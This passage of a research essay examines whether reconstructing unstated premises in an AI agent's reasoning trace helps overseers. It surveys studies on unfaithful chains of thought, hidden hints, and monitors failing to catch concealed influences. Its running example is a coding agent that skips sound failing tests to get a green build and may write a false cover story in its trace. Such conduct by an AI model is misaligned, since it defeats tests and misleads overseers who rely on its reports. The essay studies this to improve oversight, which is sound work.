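For example, if accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 of the remaining 20 percentage points, or 30%. The models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so their explanations carried information about what they would do next.

Other models could supply most of that information, however. The researchers replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer, and these substitutes delivered 88% to 95% of the gain. The small remaining advantage suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about itself that other models can't infer. It also suggests that an overseer could get most of the benefit by asking a different model why the agent might have skipped the tests.

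Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

Explanations were least useful on moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6%, compared with 43% on diabetes. Yet the models in Henselmans and colleagues' study capably defended their positions on moral dilemmas. GPT-5.2 could probably have defended its principle very well under critical questioning just before abandoning it. P3 concerns the agent's priorities and is closer to a moral dilemma than to a diagnosis, so good answers about it deserve particular caution. Mayne and colleagues also point out that their models had no clear reason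 to misreport, and they leave open what happens when a model has one.

Suppose again that 1,000 agents skip the tests, 950 relying on P2 and 50 on P3. When asked why, all 950 say that the tests were faulty, and so do 45 of the 50. Of the 995 agents that give this answer, 4.5% relied on P3, compared with 5% of all 1,000, so an overseer learns little from the answer.

Later, each of the 995 agents encounters a sound test that fails because the code is wrong. Suppose that 10% of the agents that relied on P2 skip the test by mistake, and 80% of those that relied on P3 skip it because they think the user won't care. Then 95 agents relying on P2 and 36 relying on P3 skip the test, so 27% of those that skip it are relying on P3. If these agents encounter a second sound test and skip it at the same rates, 75% of those that skip both are relying on P3.

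Nearly all of this evidence comes from what the agents did. An agent's answer mainly helps the overseer decide which cases to watch, namely failing tests that turn out to be sound. It also gives the developer grounds to act without knowing the agent's motives, because an agent that repeatedly does what it said it wouldn't do should not have permission to skip tests.

A vague answer offers neither benefit. When models in the moral-dilemma study weakened their position under critical questioning, they usually hedged. Only 2.1% of the scored cells got the lowest mark, which was for contradicting or abandoning the original position. An agent that says the tests "may be outdated" has said nothing that its later conduct could contradict. The overseer should press for a specific answer, such as which failing tests the agent would refuse to skip.

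Someone also has to save the answer, because the agent may start its next session with no memory of it. The records in *TRACE* would suit this, since software can add to them but not overwrite them. Chang and Chang illustrate this with an invented flood rescue, in which a drone finds debris in a channel that was forecast to be passable. The forecast stays on file, linked to the observation that refuted it. An overseer could file "the tests are faulty" in the same way, with the results of running the code on known dates.

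An overseer who wants to find out what the agent assumed when it skipped the first two tests should not let it see its own earlier answer. The text a model reads influences what it does, so an agent that reads "I skip only faulty tests" may start to follow that rule, even if it invented the rule after the fact. This change would be welcome in everyday work, but the agent's good behaviour would then be weak evidence of what it had assumed before.

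## How can one tell whether the model relied on a recovered premise?

A recovered premise can complete the argument, be true and have the agent's agreement without having influenced the decision. P2, the premise that the two failing date-handling tests are faulty and the code is right, fits the coding agent's three sentences well. But the agent could have skipped the tests because of P3, the premise that the user cares more about a green build than about correct dates, or because training had rewarded green builds. Calling P2 a used assumption, and not just a needed one, implies that the decision depended on it. The overseer can't establish that by reading the trace, and needs to run experiments.

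### How often traces omit what mattered

Researchers usually measure omission by planting an influence on the model's answer and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment by Miles Turpin and three co-authors, published in 2023. Turpin's team reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models' explanations never mentioned the ordering and argued in detail for the wrong answers.

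In effect, the models were relying on the unstated premise "the answer is usually B". A program that repaired one of their explanations would instead have added a premise about the subject of the question, making the argument look better.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether the written steps affected the answer. They cut traces short after each sentence and made the model answer from what was left. In other runs, they replaced a sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. The model could answer most of the science questions without any reasoning, which may be why it used the written steps so little.

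Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models usually depended less on their written reasoning. Faithfulness rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell, but *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) points out that this trend came from a single family of models.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave reasoning models six kinds of hint that pointed to an answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions, and counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested. The models switched in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in their traces in 39.7% to 89.9% of them, depending on the model.

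DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, so we can't conclude from the increase that traces have become more honest. The measured rate also depends heavily on the judge. On the same 10,276 cases, the overall rate was 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and 82.6% with a combination of keyword rules and three other models.

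The differences between hints are more useful to an overseer. Models acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% when it was presented as a professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it was presented as an answer they had given before. P3 is a guess about what somebody wants, so it is probably closer to the professor's opinion than to the unauthorised access. Final answers were far less informative than traces. A rough keyword search found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of answers.

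A coding agent would probably learn the user's priorities from old messages or files, and would seldom receive P3 as a hint in the prompt. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested this situation on 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, a county board votes on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model can learn the user's political leaning. The model gets this information in the user's message or through a tool, and in either case as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails and browsing history.

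Among answers that matched the user's preference, Gema and colleagues counted how many traces recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded it less often when the information came through a tool than when it came in a user message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. If these results carry over to coding, P3 is the kind of premise that a trace would leave out.

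Some of the matching answers may have been coincidences, however. Half of the planted preferences favoured each side, so a model that ignored them and always took a side would match about half the time. The actual match rate was between 43% and 58% in every condition. Gema and colleagues excluded cases in which the model had already taken a firm position without the cue, but this doesn't remove coincidental matches, where the cue had no influence for the model to disclose.

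Omissions also occur when nobody has planted anything. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is south of another and the reverse. Asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly answered no. Asked the reverse, it usually answered no again, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. GPT-4o-mini systematically contradicted itself like this on 13.49% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.14%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget on 0.04%. The better models' rates are very low, but the questions were simple and factual, and a model has much more room to rationalise when deciding what a user would tolerate.

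Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. If the coding agent's three sentences are accurate as far as they go, adding the right premise gives the overseer a better account of the decision. But if the agent made them up to justify a decision it had already reached, even a perfect completion would only make the false justification more convincing.

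### Inserting the premise or its denial

An overseer can test a candidate premise by inserting it into the trace, changing the facts that make it true, using it to predict new cases, or looking for it in the model's activations.

Inserting it is the cheapest. Let p be the premise and a the action. The overseer takes the trace up to the gap, adds p, and lets the model continue many times. Then the overseer does the same with the denial of p and compares how often a follows:

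Δ(p) = P(a | p) − P(a | not-p)

Barez and colleagues propose a similar criterion for stated reasons, under which an assertion was irrelevant if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. A Δ near zero is therefore evidence that the model did not rely on p. The invented numbers in this table show how many of 100 continuations end with the agent skipping the tests. P1 is the premise that a skipped test counts as a pass.

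| Premise | Skips after p | Skips after not-p | Δ(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 94 | 8 | 0.86 |
| P2 | 93 | 35 | 0.58 |
| P3 | 90 | 30 | 0.60 |

P1 has the largest effect because skipping the tests is pointless if it doesn't make the build pass. That holds whether the agent thinks the tests are faulty or thinks the user won't care, so we can't infer the agent's motives from the result. The effects of P2 and P3 are too similar to tell apart.

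Both may also be artefacts, because a model reads the inserted sentence as its own earlier reasoning and may act on it even if it would never have thought of it. The simplest control is to run the trace with nothing inserted. Suppose the agent skips the tests in 85 of 100 untouched runs. Stating P3 then adds only 5 skips and denying it removes 55, which is what one would expect of an agent that already assumed P3. If the agent skips them in only 35 untouched runs, Δ is still 0.60, but stating P3 adds 55 skips, so most of the effect comes from the inserted sentence itself.

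Comparing against the untouched runs isn't enough to show that the agent relied on P3, because an agent that had never considered the user's priorities might well decide not to skip after reading that the user cares more about correct dates. The overseer should also test a warning unrelated to P3, such as "a colleague is still reviewing these tests". If that also reduces the skips to 30, the agent is responding to any reason for caution.

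An inserted sentence can also be so unlike the model's own writing that it disturbs everything after it. *LIFT* (2025) includes a check that avoids this problem because it only removes text. It measures how much less likely the answer becomes when a step and everything after it are gone:

drop at step i = log P(answer | whole trace) − log P(answer | steps before i)

An overseer can delete the agent's three sentences, though not a premise the agent never wrote. If the agent then skips the tests just as often, it probably decided to skip them before it wrote anything. Inserting premises into the trace would show only whether the overseer can persuade the agent to run the tests.

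### Why reading is a poor substitute

These experiments take many runs, so it would be convenient if a careful reader could see which parts of a trace mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether language models can. They took solutions to mathematics problems by small Qwen3 models and restarted each one 50 times from every step. The importance of a step is the change it makes to the chance of reaching the same final answer:

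importance of step = P(same answer | trace including the step) − P(same answer | trace before the step)

In one solution, the model made two similar-looking remarks about a possible error. It first wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again, which changed nothing. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance of reaching its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

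Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it moved the chance by more than 10 percentage points. In the main test, only 1.8% of the steps qualified. They then asked other models to pick out these steps from the text, and scored how well each model ranked them above the rest. Random ranking would score about 0.02. Perfect scores were impossible because the importance estimates were noisy, so the researchers estimated a realistic maximum, roughly 0.6, by calculating how well one half of the restarts predicted the results of the other half.

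The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of the maximum. Models trained for the task scored 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions with wrong answers, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on solutions with right ones. Even the higher scores may overstate their ability, because in many of the wrong solutions the decisive step was the one that announced the answer, which is easy to spot. The study covers only small models and mathematics, and a judge might do better on ordinary decisions. Still, when a monitor reads a trace once and reports which premise "drove" an agent's decision, it is making the kind of claim that these judges mostly got wrong.

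A step can also be logically necessary but have no measured importance. Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a logical expression that it can always get right. One step works out a part of the expression that the answer depends on. But if the researchers restart the model just before that step, it works out the same part again, so the step doesn't change the odds of a correct answer. P1 could behave the same way, because an agent that has read the release rules will rely on them whether or not anyone writes P1 into its trace. This is why denying a premise can be much more informative than stating it.

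Du and colleagues also added a misleading cue to 100 moral anecdotes. The share of responses with at least one consequential step was 58% without the cue and 15% with it. The cue had often fixed the verdict before the reasoning started, so even the steps that mentioned it had no effect. A sentence in the chain of thought can therefore mention a real influence without itself affecting the verdict, and an overseer who tested only that sentence would wrongly conclude that the influence had no effect.

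### Changing the facts

The overseer can also change the agent's environment and rerun the task, rather than edit the trace. To make P1 false, the overseer changes the release rules in a test copy of the project so that a skipped test counts as a failure. To make P2 false, they repair the tests and put a real date error in the code. To make P3 false, they add a line to the user's instructions saying that correct dates matter more than the deadline. The agent then writes the whole trace itself, so it contains no sentences inserted by the overseer.

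Suppose that in the starting version the tests are faulty, the user has put the green build first, and the agent skips the tests in 96 of 100 runs. With the new release rules it skips them in only 5, so the decision depends on P1. The table shows the invented results for P2 and P3.

| | User puts the green build first | User puts correct dates first |
|---|---|---|
| Tests are faulty | 96 | 91 |
| Tests are sound | 88 | 12 |

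Either premise is enough for this agent to skip the tests. Changing both facts cuts the skips from 96 to 12, but changing only one cuts them to 88 or 91, because the other premise still supports the decision. An overseer who changed one fact at a time would wrongly conclude that neither premise mattered much. An agent that relied only on P2 would skip the tests only in the top row, and one that relied only on P3 would skip them only in the left column. Ten candidate premises would give 1,024 combinations, so the overseer has to choose a few that matter. The 88 is probably the most important number in this table, because it is the number of agents that disabled sound tests.

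The method fails if the agent doesn't notice the change. If an agent assumes that the tests are faulty without opening them, repairing them won't affect its belief or its behaviour, and the overseer will wrongly conclude that it didn't rely on P2. A separate run can check whether the agent can tell sound tests from faulty ones. Gema and colleagues did something similar by giving 11 of their models only the planted material and asking which preference it revealed. All 11 were right more than 80% of the time. As they say, this shows that the models could read the material, not that it affected their answers in the main task.

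Conversely, the edit may change more than the premise. A line about correct dates is an explicit instruction, which an obedient agent will follow whatever it had assumed before. The overseer can test how much of the effect comes from adding any new instruction by trying an equally prominent line about something else, such as the length of the release notes. To separate obedience from a prior assumption, the overseer can also replace the instruction with indirect evidence that dates matter, such as an old complaint from the user about wrong dates.

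Staged facts can also make an agent suspect that it is being tested. Gema and colleagues found signs of this in 14.1% of Kimi K2.6's traces in one condition, and they excluded such traces from most of their analyses. This is sensible, but it works only when the model writes its suspicion down.

Reruns show what an agent tends to do in a given situation, but an agent that relies on P2 nine times out of ten may still have relied on P3 in the original decision. The overseer needs to know the tendency when deciding what the agent may do next. If the overseer is trying to explain a particular incident, the tendency gives only a probability that the agent relied on P2.

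### Predicting new cases

If the agent relied on P3, it should take similar shortcuts on other tasks. The overseer could test this by giving the agent a billing program that displays a warning about rounding errors, with a demonstration due in an hour. P3 suggests that the agent will hide the warning, whereas P2, which is about two faulty date tests, gives no reason to expect this.

Arcuschin and colleagues apply the same idea to stated reasons by reversing questions. If Gemini had relied on the comparison of hemispheres, it would have answered "yes" to the reversed question. Its answers fit a general leaning towards "no" better. The researchers counted a pair of questions only if accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned at least 5 points towards "yes" or "no" across that group of questions, and the error was in the same direction as the leaning.

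Even under these strict rules, some pairs qualified by chance. With many more responses per question for eight of the models with low rates, only 76% of the contradictory pairs still qualified on average. An overseer who selects the agents that look worst should also test them again on fresh cases, because some of them looked bad only by chance.

A successful prediction may also have little to do with the premise. If 80% of all coding agents hide the warning, one can predict that this one will too without knowing its premises. In Mayne and colleagues' study, many of the substitute explanations predicted behaviour about as well as the real ones. The overseer should write down beforehand what the agent would do if it relied on P2, on P3, or on a simple habit of silencing failures, and choose cases where these predictions differ. An agent acting from habit would hide the warning even when the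 user has asked to see every warning, whereas one relying on P3 would not.

A failed prediction is ambiguous too, because the overseer may have worded the premise too broadly. Perhaps the agent believes that this user doesn't care about dates but would be furious about money. It therefore makes sense to start with cases close to the original, such as a failing test of time zones, and move to less similar ones until the prediction fails.

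### Looking inside the model

A researcher with access to the model's activations can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some piece of information from them. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models' leanings towards yes or no could be partly predicted from their activations before the reasoning began. In principle, one could use a probe to check for P3 just before the agent writes that it will skip the tests.

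Finding a premise in the model's activations would not show that the model used it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the problem with 200 code-security tasks in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They fed a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model its own analyses and trained probes on its activations to tell whether each analysis identified a vulnerability, traced the flow of data or assessed whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. The probes achieved areas under the curve between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. But classifiers given only the text did about as well, and the probes' advantage over them was no greater on the model's own analyses than on another model's. The probes may therefore have been detecting what the model was reading rather than how it had reached its verdict.

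Although the trace doesn't state the premise, the agent has read the test code and the user's messages, so a probe for "the tests are faulty" could succeed just because the test code contains an obvious mistake. A classifier trained on the same input text is the natural control here too.

A stronger control is to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. Li and colleagues took the direction that their vulnerability probe had found and replaced the model's activation along it with an average value. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 cases for each of five random directions. This is weak evidence that the direction mattered, because the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance and the researchers couldn't read a verdict from both versions in 23 of the 59 cases.

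Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, had less success with two small Qwen models. They suppressed the steps that a standard attribution method had marked as most influential, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from suppressing other steps at matched positions. Of the 70 comparisons that showed any difference, 33 showed a larger loss for the marked steps, as expected, and 37 showed a smaller one. Without the matched steps, they might have mistaken the accuracy lost from suppressing any step for evidence that they had found the model's reasoning.

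### When the monitor and the mechanism disagree

Li and colleagues used the security tasks to show that evidence about a model's internals doesn't guarantee a useful monitor. A jury of three OpenAI models received the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer, and labelled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. On the 14-billion-parameter model's analyses, the jury matched the human label 42% of the time, whereas always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. Across the three models tested, the jury identified only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses.

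In one case, a model explained that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory and cause an overflow. The jury accepted this explanation, but it is wrong because the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. A monitor could make the same mistake with P2 if the agent wrote a fluent but false account of leap years, even if the agent sincerely relied on it.

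The researchers deliberately included many cases that an earlier monitor got wrong, so the 42% does not estimate everyday performance. They also expect newer models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to monitor better. But a human expert with the same materials agreed moderately well with the original human labels, so the jury had enough information to do better.

Li and colleagues' other case study had the opposite result. They gave the same DeepSeek model 398 multiple-choice questions, with and without a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer. In 48 cases the model answered correctly without the statement and switched to the wrong answer with it. On a balanced sample of 22 cases, a GPT-5.4 monitor with the answer key identified every case in which the statement had changed the answer. So did a rule that used only the final answer, so we can't infer anything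 about the trace from the monitor's success.

The researchers then tried to find where in the model the professor's opinion took effect. They copied activations from the run without the professor into the run with one, and measured how far this restored the model's preference for the correct answer:

restoration = (margin after copying − margin with hint) ÷ (margin without hint − margin with hint)

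The margin is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the hinted one. If the margin is 4 without the hint, −2 with it and 1 after copying, then copying restored 3 of the 6 lost points, or one half. Seven versions of this test found no place where copying reliably helped more in the changed cases than in the unchanged ones. The influence may be spread across the model, or the method may be too crude to find it. In a selected set of traces, 73% mentioned the professor, but the experiments couldn't establish whether those mentions reflected how the hint worked.

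P3 would probably be harder to locate than a professor's opinion, because nobody planted it and no pair of runs differs only in whether the agent holds it. For now, changing the facts seems the most practical of the four methods for a coding agent. It needs no access to the activations, and it can show that an agent disables sound tests, even if the overseer never learns why.

Li and colleagues recommend that anyone making a claim about a trace state which links in the argument are supported, unsupported or assumed. From the invented results above, an overseer could report that the agent's decision depends on P1 and on at least one of P2 and P3, but not yet that the three sentences describe how the agent decided or that a monitor reading them would notice P3 in the next task.

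## Would recovered premises help a monitor catch misbehaviour?

Monitors already catch a good deal of misconduct by reading traces. Recovering premises for a monitor is worth the effort only if they help it catch more misconduct than it would by reading the trace alone.

### What monitors achieve by reading

The broadest tests of reading traces are a suite of monitorability evaluations that Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published in December 2025. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) ran six of them on 12 models and describes three types. In an intervention evaluation, researchers add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and measure whether it changes the model's behaviour. A monitor then reads the trace, but not the final answer, and judges whether the addition influenced the model. A process evaluation tests whether the trace reveals the steps needed to solve the task, and an outcome-property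 evaluation tests whether the trace predicts something about the response, such as cheating.

The usual score is g-mean²:

g-mean² = share of positive cases flagged × share of negative cases passed

*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) puts OpenAI's overall result at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. A monitor would score about 0.76 if it correctly judged 87% of the cases it should flag and 87% of those it shouldn't. Tossing a coin would score 0.25, and flagging everything would score 0. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) notes that longer traces were generally easier to monitor.

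*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) rates the legibility and coverage of traces, but does not measure what a monitor detects in them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores each trace from 0 to 4 on both scales. A coverage score of 2 means several important steps are missing, and a 4 means none are. To check the ratings, the researchers deleted paragraphs and key steps from good traces, and the coverage scores fell as they should. The five models they then rated on hard exam questions and puzzles all averaged more than 95% of full marks on both scales.

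Traces like these seem to contain few gaps for a premise-finder to fill, but the researchers rated only traces that led to correct answers, and they counted a step as missing only if the user couldn't easily supply it. Exam questions also don't involve permissions or a user's priorities, where an overseer would most like to find hidden assumptions.

Checking an argument is harder than following it. In September 2026, Yeadon and colleagues tested eight monitors on the physics solutions the team had collected. Without the reference answer, the monitors' balanced accuracy (the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed) was 0.637, where 0.5 is chance. It rose to 0.796 when the monitors also received the answer and a statement that it was correct. Nearly all the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with wrong final answers, where a monitor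 only had to compare two answers. On the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, the monitors caught slightly fewer errors with the reference answer than without it, though the drop could be due to chance.

Yeadon and colleagues' annotators did not label a plausible claim as false just because its justification was incomplete. By that standard, a missing premise is not an error, so a monitor that flagged every gap would raise many false alarms.

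A prompted monitor can also miss information in the text it reads. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues assembled nine tasks on which GPT-5.2 fell short when the test material differed from the examples used for tuning. In one, the monitor reads the beginning of a trace and predicts whether the model will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. The researchers established the right answers by continuing each trace 50 times. The right answer was yes for half of the traces, but GPT-5.2 answered yes for at least 93% of them. On six of the nine tasks, the best method that didn't use a language model as the reader beat GPT-5.2. Those methods included classifiers of the model's activations and one that only counts words. They were trained on labelled examples, but the word-counting method used only text that GPT-5.2 also had. Predicting when a trace will end doesn't depend on a missing premise, so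 reconstructing premises would probably not have helped with that task.

### Does it help to know what to look for?

Reconstruction would give a monitor more specific questions. "Has the agent done anything wrong?" might become "Is the agent assuming that the user cares more about the green light than about correct dates?", which is P3. Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *OwlSight*, offer some indirect evidence on whether that helps. (This is Lewen Yan's group, not the one that tested instructions with hidden flaws.)

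OwlSight, a small model with 4 billion parameters, reads a trace together with a description of what to look for. The description can be specific, such as whether a particular authority's opinion moved the model towards answer B, or general, such as whether the model gives in to outside pressure. The test set had 15,971 traces in 11 categories. The table gives average g-mean² scores for OwlSight and four general-purpose models.

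| Monitor | Specific description | General description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| OwlSight | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Specific descriptions helped Grok and Qwen a lot and made no difference to the other two general-purpose models. On OpenAI's intervention evaluation with science questions, Qwen scored 0.995 with the specific description and 0.28 with the general one. But on reward hacking, where a model games its objective, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.11 with specific descriptions and 0.58 with general ones. Scores for the two kinds of description are only roughly comparable, because the same trace can count as positive under one and negative under the other.

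OwlSight itself scored only 0.18 and 0.41 on reward hacking and 0.49 and 0.46 on deception, the two categories closest to the skipped tests. The specific descriptions also came from people and programs that knew the task, whereas a premise-finder would have to infer the right description from the trace.

### The nearest comparisons

No study that directly compares a monitor that reconstructs premises with one that only reads has come to light. Two studies test something similar.

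In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) had language models link each step of a mathematical solution to the earlier steps it depends on, its premises, and then check each step against those premises alone. Accuracy in identifying errors rose by 6 to 16 percentage points. However, all the premises were already stated in the solution. The researchers expected the method to work because irrelevant text distracts models. Reconstructing unstated premises adds text, some of which will be irrelevant, so it could make a monitor worse.

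Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) come closer to unstated premises in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*. In one test, they deleted 484 requirements, such as a rule for scoring unanswered questions, from the documents describing 100 software projects. A monitor had to find behaviour in the code that the shortened documents no longer specified. It received either the ordinary files or the same material organised by a program that groups related pieces of code and links the groups. Seven of the eight models tested had higher F1 scores for finding the missing requirements when they received the organised version. GPT-5.6 Terra improved from 0.275 to 0.392, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 0.456 to 0.505.

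Another test used 100 real sessions in which a user later objected to something a coding agent had done. The monitor saw only what came before the objection and had to pick the decision that most needed the user's confirmation. GPT-5.6 Sol cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 55% of sessions with the ordinary record and 61% with the organised one. Every session contained such a decision, so these scores don't measure false alarms.

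These results show that monitors overlook many unapproved choices when they only read, and that arranging the evidence better helps somewhat. The organising program doesn't write any premises, so the benefit of adding them is still only inferred.

### Which cases would benefit

Recovering premises is most promising when an agent writes honestly but starts from a bad assumption. Suppose the coding agent assumes it may skip tests without asking. Its trace contains no sign of bad intent, so a monitor looking for bad intent will pass it. A monitor that writes down the premise "the agent has permission to skip tests" can compare it with the release instructions. The monitor can also check a mistaken factual premise, such as P2, that the tests are faulty. If the premise concerns goals, the overseer can ask the user.

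Sun and colleagues connected their review system to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and gave Codex a plan that listed accuracy and recall as measures of success but didn't rank them. Codex asked the user which mattered more, and the user chose accuracy, whereas without the review system Codex didn't raise the issue. This was one of five cases that the researchers had adapted from known problems, so it illustrates the benefit but doesn't measure it.

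Recovering unstated premises adds little when the misconduct is already explicit in the trace. Duzan and Cooper Stickland told seven models to let an irrelevant detail influence their answers and to conceal its influence. The models often repeated the instruction in their traces, and a monitor based on GPT-5 detected 60% to 94% of the resulting changes, depending on the task.

In the same experiment, detection was much harder when the decisive step was absent. In another version, the detail appeared only as a passing remark, for instance that people had criticised an airline's labour practices. On everyday choices such as booking a flight, the monitor's detection rate fell from 62% to 16%. On hard multiple-choice questions, where the correct answers to the worked examples were all in the same position, it detected 5% of the changes for six of the seven models. The exception was choosing a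 programming library, where it detected 93%, so the problem may be less severe for some coding decisions.

These low rates are discouraging because the researchers told the monitor exactly which detail they had added, which is as much as a perfect premise-finder could have done. The monitor still found no sign of that detail's influence in most of the traces about everyday choices. A model that switches airlines because of labour practices may write a sensible paragraph about prices and departure times, with no obvious gap for a premise-finder to fill.

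Harder tasks don't always force the premise into the open. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, used a thyroid diagnosis task and selected cases in which the models had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a trace. They removed one fact about the patient at a time and calculated a lower limit on how often it had mattered:

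share influenced ≥ (correct with the fact − correct without it) ÷ correct with the fact

For example, if a model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't, sex influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers it gave when it knew. In the experiment, the figure was at least 19% for sex and 24% for one clinical attribute, but both influences were almost always missing from the traces. Bürger and colleagues explain that a model may need the trace for one part of a task, such as converting laboratory values, and use another fact without writing anything about it.

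Detection rose from 12% to 51% when Duzan and Cooper Stickland replaced the remark with a chain of facts that the models had to work through in writing. In the chain, one company operates the airline, a second does the ground handling, and the second was fined for withholding overtime pay. An assumption like P3 doesn't require this kind of written reasoning.

Reconstruction probably works worst on cover stories. An agent hiding P3 can write P2 into its trace instead, with a plausible remark about leap years. The argument then has fewer gaps than the honest version, and the premise-finder will supply any premises it still needs to be convincing.

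### Counting the false alarms

Even where reconstruction can help, it may produce more alarms than anyone can investigate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor examines 10,000 traces, of which 20 are bad. Each trace has eight gaps. The monitor wrongly flags 1% of the gaps in good traces and catches 80% of the bad traces. The chance that a good trace receives at least one false flag is

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 7.7%

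That gives 16 hits and about 770 false alarms among the 9,980 good traces, so only about one alarm in 49 is real. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per alarm, checking them all takes about 131 hours, or more than eight hours for each bad trace found.

The calculation assumes that false flags are independent. If they cluster in the same traces, there will be fewer false alarms, but never fewer than about 100 at this error rate. A 1% rate is also fairly optimistic. Over eight gaps, a monitor with that rate would pass 92.3% of good traces. Only one of Yeadon and colleagues' eight monitors, Claude Fable 5, did better on sound physics solutions without the answer, passing 96.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 82.2%, which would mean almost 1,800 false alarms here, and the weakest monitor passed 7.8%.

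The monitor could rank the gaps by stakes and raise an alarm only about the most serious. Sun and colleagues use a similar two-level ranking. A decision that breaks an explicit constraint or risks substantial rework must be disclosed, while a reversible, lower-risk decision is only worth disclosing. For the coding agent, an assumption about permission to disable tests would rank above one about the wording of the release notes.

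The next table continues the invented example, on the assumption that ranking by stakes misses one of the 16 bad traces if the monitor considers two gaps per trace, and four if it considers only one.

| Gaps considered per trace | False alarms | Hits | Real alarms | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 771 | 16 | 2% | 131 hours |
| The two most serious | 199 | 15 | 7% | 36 hours |
| The most serious one | 100 | 12 | 11% | 19 hours |

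Considering two gaps instead of one finds three more bad traces and takes another 17 hours. Considering all eight instead of two finds only one more and takes another 95 hours. But the table uses a 1% error rate throughout, and a monitor may wrongly flag serious gaps more often than trivial ones. If it wrongly flagged 4% of the two most serious gaps, there would be about 780 false alarms again.

Quick automated checks would help more than ranking in some cases. A program can look up whether a skipped test counts as a pass (P1) before a person sees the alarm. If such checks cleared nine out of ten of the 771 false alarms, 77 would remain. Many of those would be about P3, which has no such check.

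Reconstruction also takes more computation than reading alone. A monitor that only reads may need one call to a language model per trace. Suppose that a trace has eight gaps, and that reconstruction needs one call to find them, then one call per gap to propose premises and three per gap to check the candidates. That makes 33 calls. Sun and colleagues' real sessions averaged about 54,000 tokens, so rereading the whole session for each call would take about 1.8 million tokens. Storing the processed text or sending only the relevant part would reduce the computation. Developers could also reserve reconstruction for traces that end in an action that is hard to undo, such as publishing a release or deleting data.

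The experiment in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) shows why using a smaller model as the monitor instead could be risky. Smaller models will still be tempting, and the paper says companies already rely on small monitors because they are faster and cheaper.

### Explaining misconduct away

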